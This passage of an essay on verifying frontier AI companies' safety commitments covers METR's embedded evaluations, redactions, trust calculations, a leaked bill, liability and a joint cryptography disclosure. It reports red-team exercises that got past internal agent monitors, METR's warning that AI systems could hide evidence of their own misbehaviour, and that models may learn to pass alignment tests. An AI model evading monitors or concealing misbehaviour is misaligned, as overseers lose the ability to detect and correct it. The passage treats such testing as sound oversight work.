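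SE Gyges wrote a month before METR's access began, and METR's first reports since then give mixed evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left that out. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, though nothing indicates that METR's review prompted this.

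### Conclusions without the evidence

The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

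Anthropic's reason is good, because sharing details of capability can make a close race more dangerous, as in the 2013 race model. But rivals then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A simple calculation shows how much such a report should change a rival's mind. Suppose the rival is 65% sure that Anthropic keeps a norm, just under the two-thirds it needs in the two-company game. An evaluator then reports that Anthropic has kept it. If the evaluator would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the rival's confidence should rise to

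0.65 × 0.95 / (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30) ≈ 0.85.

That is more than enough, but if the evaluator misses 90% of violations, the same report raises the rival's confidence only to about 0.66, which is still slightly too low. The report's value depends almost entirely on how often the evaluator would catch and report a violation, which redactions make harder for a rival to judge.

### What access can verify

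| A company's claim | Could an embedded evaluator confirm it? |
|---|---|
| It ran the tests it described | Largely, by watching them or reading the records |
| It delayed or slowed a training run | Largely, from records of computing use |
| Its monitoring catches AI agents that misbehave | Partly, since testers can find holes but cannot prove that none remain |
| It has no undisclosed project | Partly, since evaluators may not know where to look |
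| Its models will not try to escape human control | Not yet |
| It will have the same policy next year | No |

By late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, to improve safety. Outsiders had no evidence of this beyond the companies' own statements. The claim is one of the easier ones to check, because someone with access to the computing records and the engineers could confirm it in days without publishing how capable the models were.

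METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. In an exercise published that October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies can fix those, but later testers may find others.

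Hidden work is harder for evaluators to find, because a company may restrict its most sensitive projects to a few people, and access like an ordinary employee's would not reveal them. Conversations with staff help, since one worried engineer can tell an evaluator where to look. METR warned in October that AI systems could also cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so an honest company might unknowingly give its evaluators false records. METR wants companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

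Even full access cannot settle whether a model is under control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Auditors need a definite claim to check, but companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might undermine its overseers. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

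Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards out of private judgements. Anthropic's redactions conflict directly with this. Both sides have a point, and a partial answer might be to publish evidence about models' behaviour but withhold details of how the company makes them more capable. However, METR's November report suggests that the two are hard to separate when the subject is how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

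Evaluators cannot verify what a developer will decide in the future. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and METR could not have ruled that out by inspecting the company in January. METR might have heard about the plan early, but an unannounced policy change is non-public information, so under the present terms Anthropic could presumably have removed any warning about it.

Giving outsiders this much access also creates a security risk. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key that worked only for publicly available models, and they later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator embedded in several companies would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted secrets from all of them.

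### How far OpenAI and Google have gone

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would have evaluators with similar access. The October exercise did open OpenAI to outsiders, but they tested one system for three weeks, which is much less than ongoing access to the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all took part. The pilot assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally. METR's publications cover only its own work, so OpenAI or Google may have arrangements with other evaluators.

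METR's reports can convince OpenAI that Anthropic keeps its word, but they give Anthropic no evidence about OpenAI. Suppose a company has reason to keep a norm only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will keep it. If OpenAI becomes 85% sure of Anthropic while Anthropic stays 65% sure of OpenAI, Anthropic still has reason to break the norm. OpenAI, knowing this, should then become less sure of Anthropic. The reports can support a joint commitment only if outside evaluators have comparable access to both companies.

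### Amodei's principles and the leaked bill

In his November essay, Amodei set out five elements that he thinks American AI legislation should have at a minimum:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors by themselves
5. pacing the frontier of AI

The government would learn what a company is doing from risk assessments, audits and evaluators. The speed limit and pacing would restrict the company's actions and are the part that could make it lose its lead. They also depend on evaluators who can see the company's internal work.

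Anthropic has started to act on the list without waiting for a law. METR's access matches the third element. The training delay, the hold on general releases and the staff moves it announced in November are steps towards slower development. Amodei calls such actions "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hopes to formalise them. Until he does, Anthropic can reverse them at any time, so rivals cannot rely on them when making their own plans.

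On October 16, Politico published the confidential text of a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was more cautious than the essays by Anthropic's chief executive. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

In June, Amodei had proposed having a government agency, or private testers it authorised, evaluate models. But the leaked bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, so a developer could shop around for a lenient one.

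Another difference is the power to stop a release, which Amodei had compared to grounding an unsafe aeroplane. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Involving a judge has some merit, given that the Defense Department had punished Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing its terms. But the standard of proof looks too high. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, the government could rarely show that a catastrophe was imminent, even when the danger was serious.

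The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic answered that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei took a clearer position in an essay the following month, which Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Mowshowitz agrees and would accept federal limits on state laws about matters such as deepfakes or content labels, but not about frontier AI.

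Amodei answers the objection that slowing down would help China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose.

### Suing a developer that ignores its reputation

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. A developer that no longer cares what recruits or rivals think of it can ignore a scorecard and decline to join SAFA, but it can still be sued in a state where it does business.

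California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI had signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, but California did not need its consent to sue and could bring a similar case against a developer that had signed neither.

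On the day of the accord, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before the first break-ins. What OpenAI knew may matter a great deal, because it is harder for a company to call an accident unforeseeable if its own staff warned of it.

The accord could acquire some force without becoming law. A company that sets up all four layers creates a record of every warning that reached its directors. In negligence cases, American courts also treat an industry's usual practice as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires. If most frontier developers hire independent evaluators, a developer that refuses will have to explain why.

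Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $100 million, and leaving it out adds a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth having. If the company thinks a victim would have a 40% chance of winning in court, its expected liability is $80 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If an evaluator's report raises the victim's chance to 70%, the expected liability becomes $140 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

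The same calculation gives companies a reason to avoid candid evaluators. An executive who expects a report to end up in court may limit the evaluators' access or redact more of their findings. A law requiring evaluation would stop companies from skipping it, which is one argument for Amodei's view that liability and regulation should work together. Mowshowitz likewise considers liability vital but not enough.

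Lawsuits also usually come after the damage. As Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019, they are limited when harm is hard to trace or too large for a company to pay for. A judgment from a California court may have little effect on a foreign developer that has published its model and has no assets in the United States.

### A secret that both companies wanted to keep

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. Both withheld the names of the algorithms and the methods their models had used. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum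 computers. Both companies also decided to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

The American government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). The agency checked the claim without making the dangerous part public, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on the companies. Embedded evaluators are meant to do roughly the same for safety promises.

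The statement is good evidence that two companies that have long distrusted each other can act together quickly. If their discoveries overlap, acting together also took some trust, since Anthropic's silence would have achieved little if OpenAI had published. But neither had much reason to publish, because the first to do so, while winning scientific credit, would also have helped criminals attack systems that both companies and their customers use.

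In the two-company game, suppose each company gets 4 if both stay silent and 1 if it alone publishes. It gets 0 if it stays silent while the other publishes, and 0.5 if both publish. The trust that each needs in the other is then

(0.5 − 0) / ((4 − 1) + (0.5 − 0)) = 1/7,

compared with two-thirds in the original example. Even companies that think badly of each other can usually manage that.

A company that holds back its best model may lose customers every week to a rival that releases one, and some of them will not return. A company loses no sales by keeping quiet about a flaw in encryption, whether or not its competitors do the same. Agreeing to keep an attack method secret also carries little of the antitrust risk of agreeing to delay a product. The joint statement is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would wait if Anthropic needed another three months to make a model safe.
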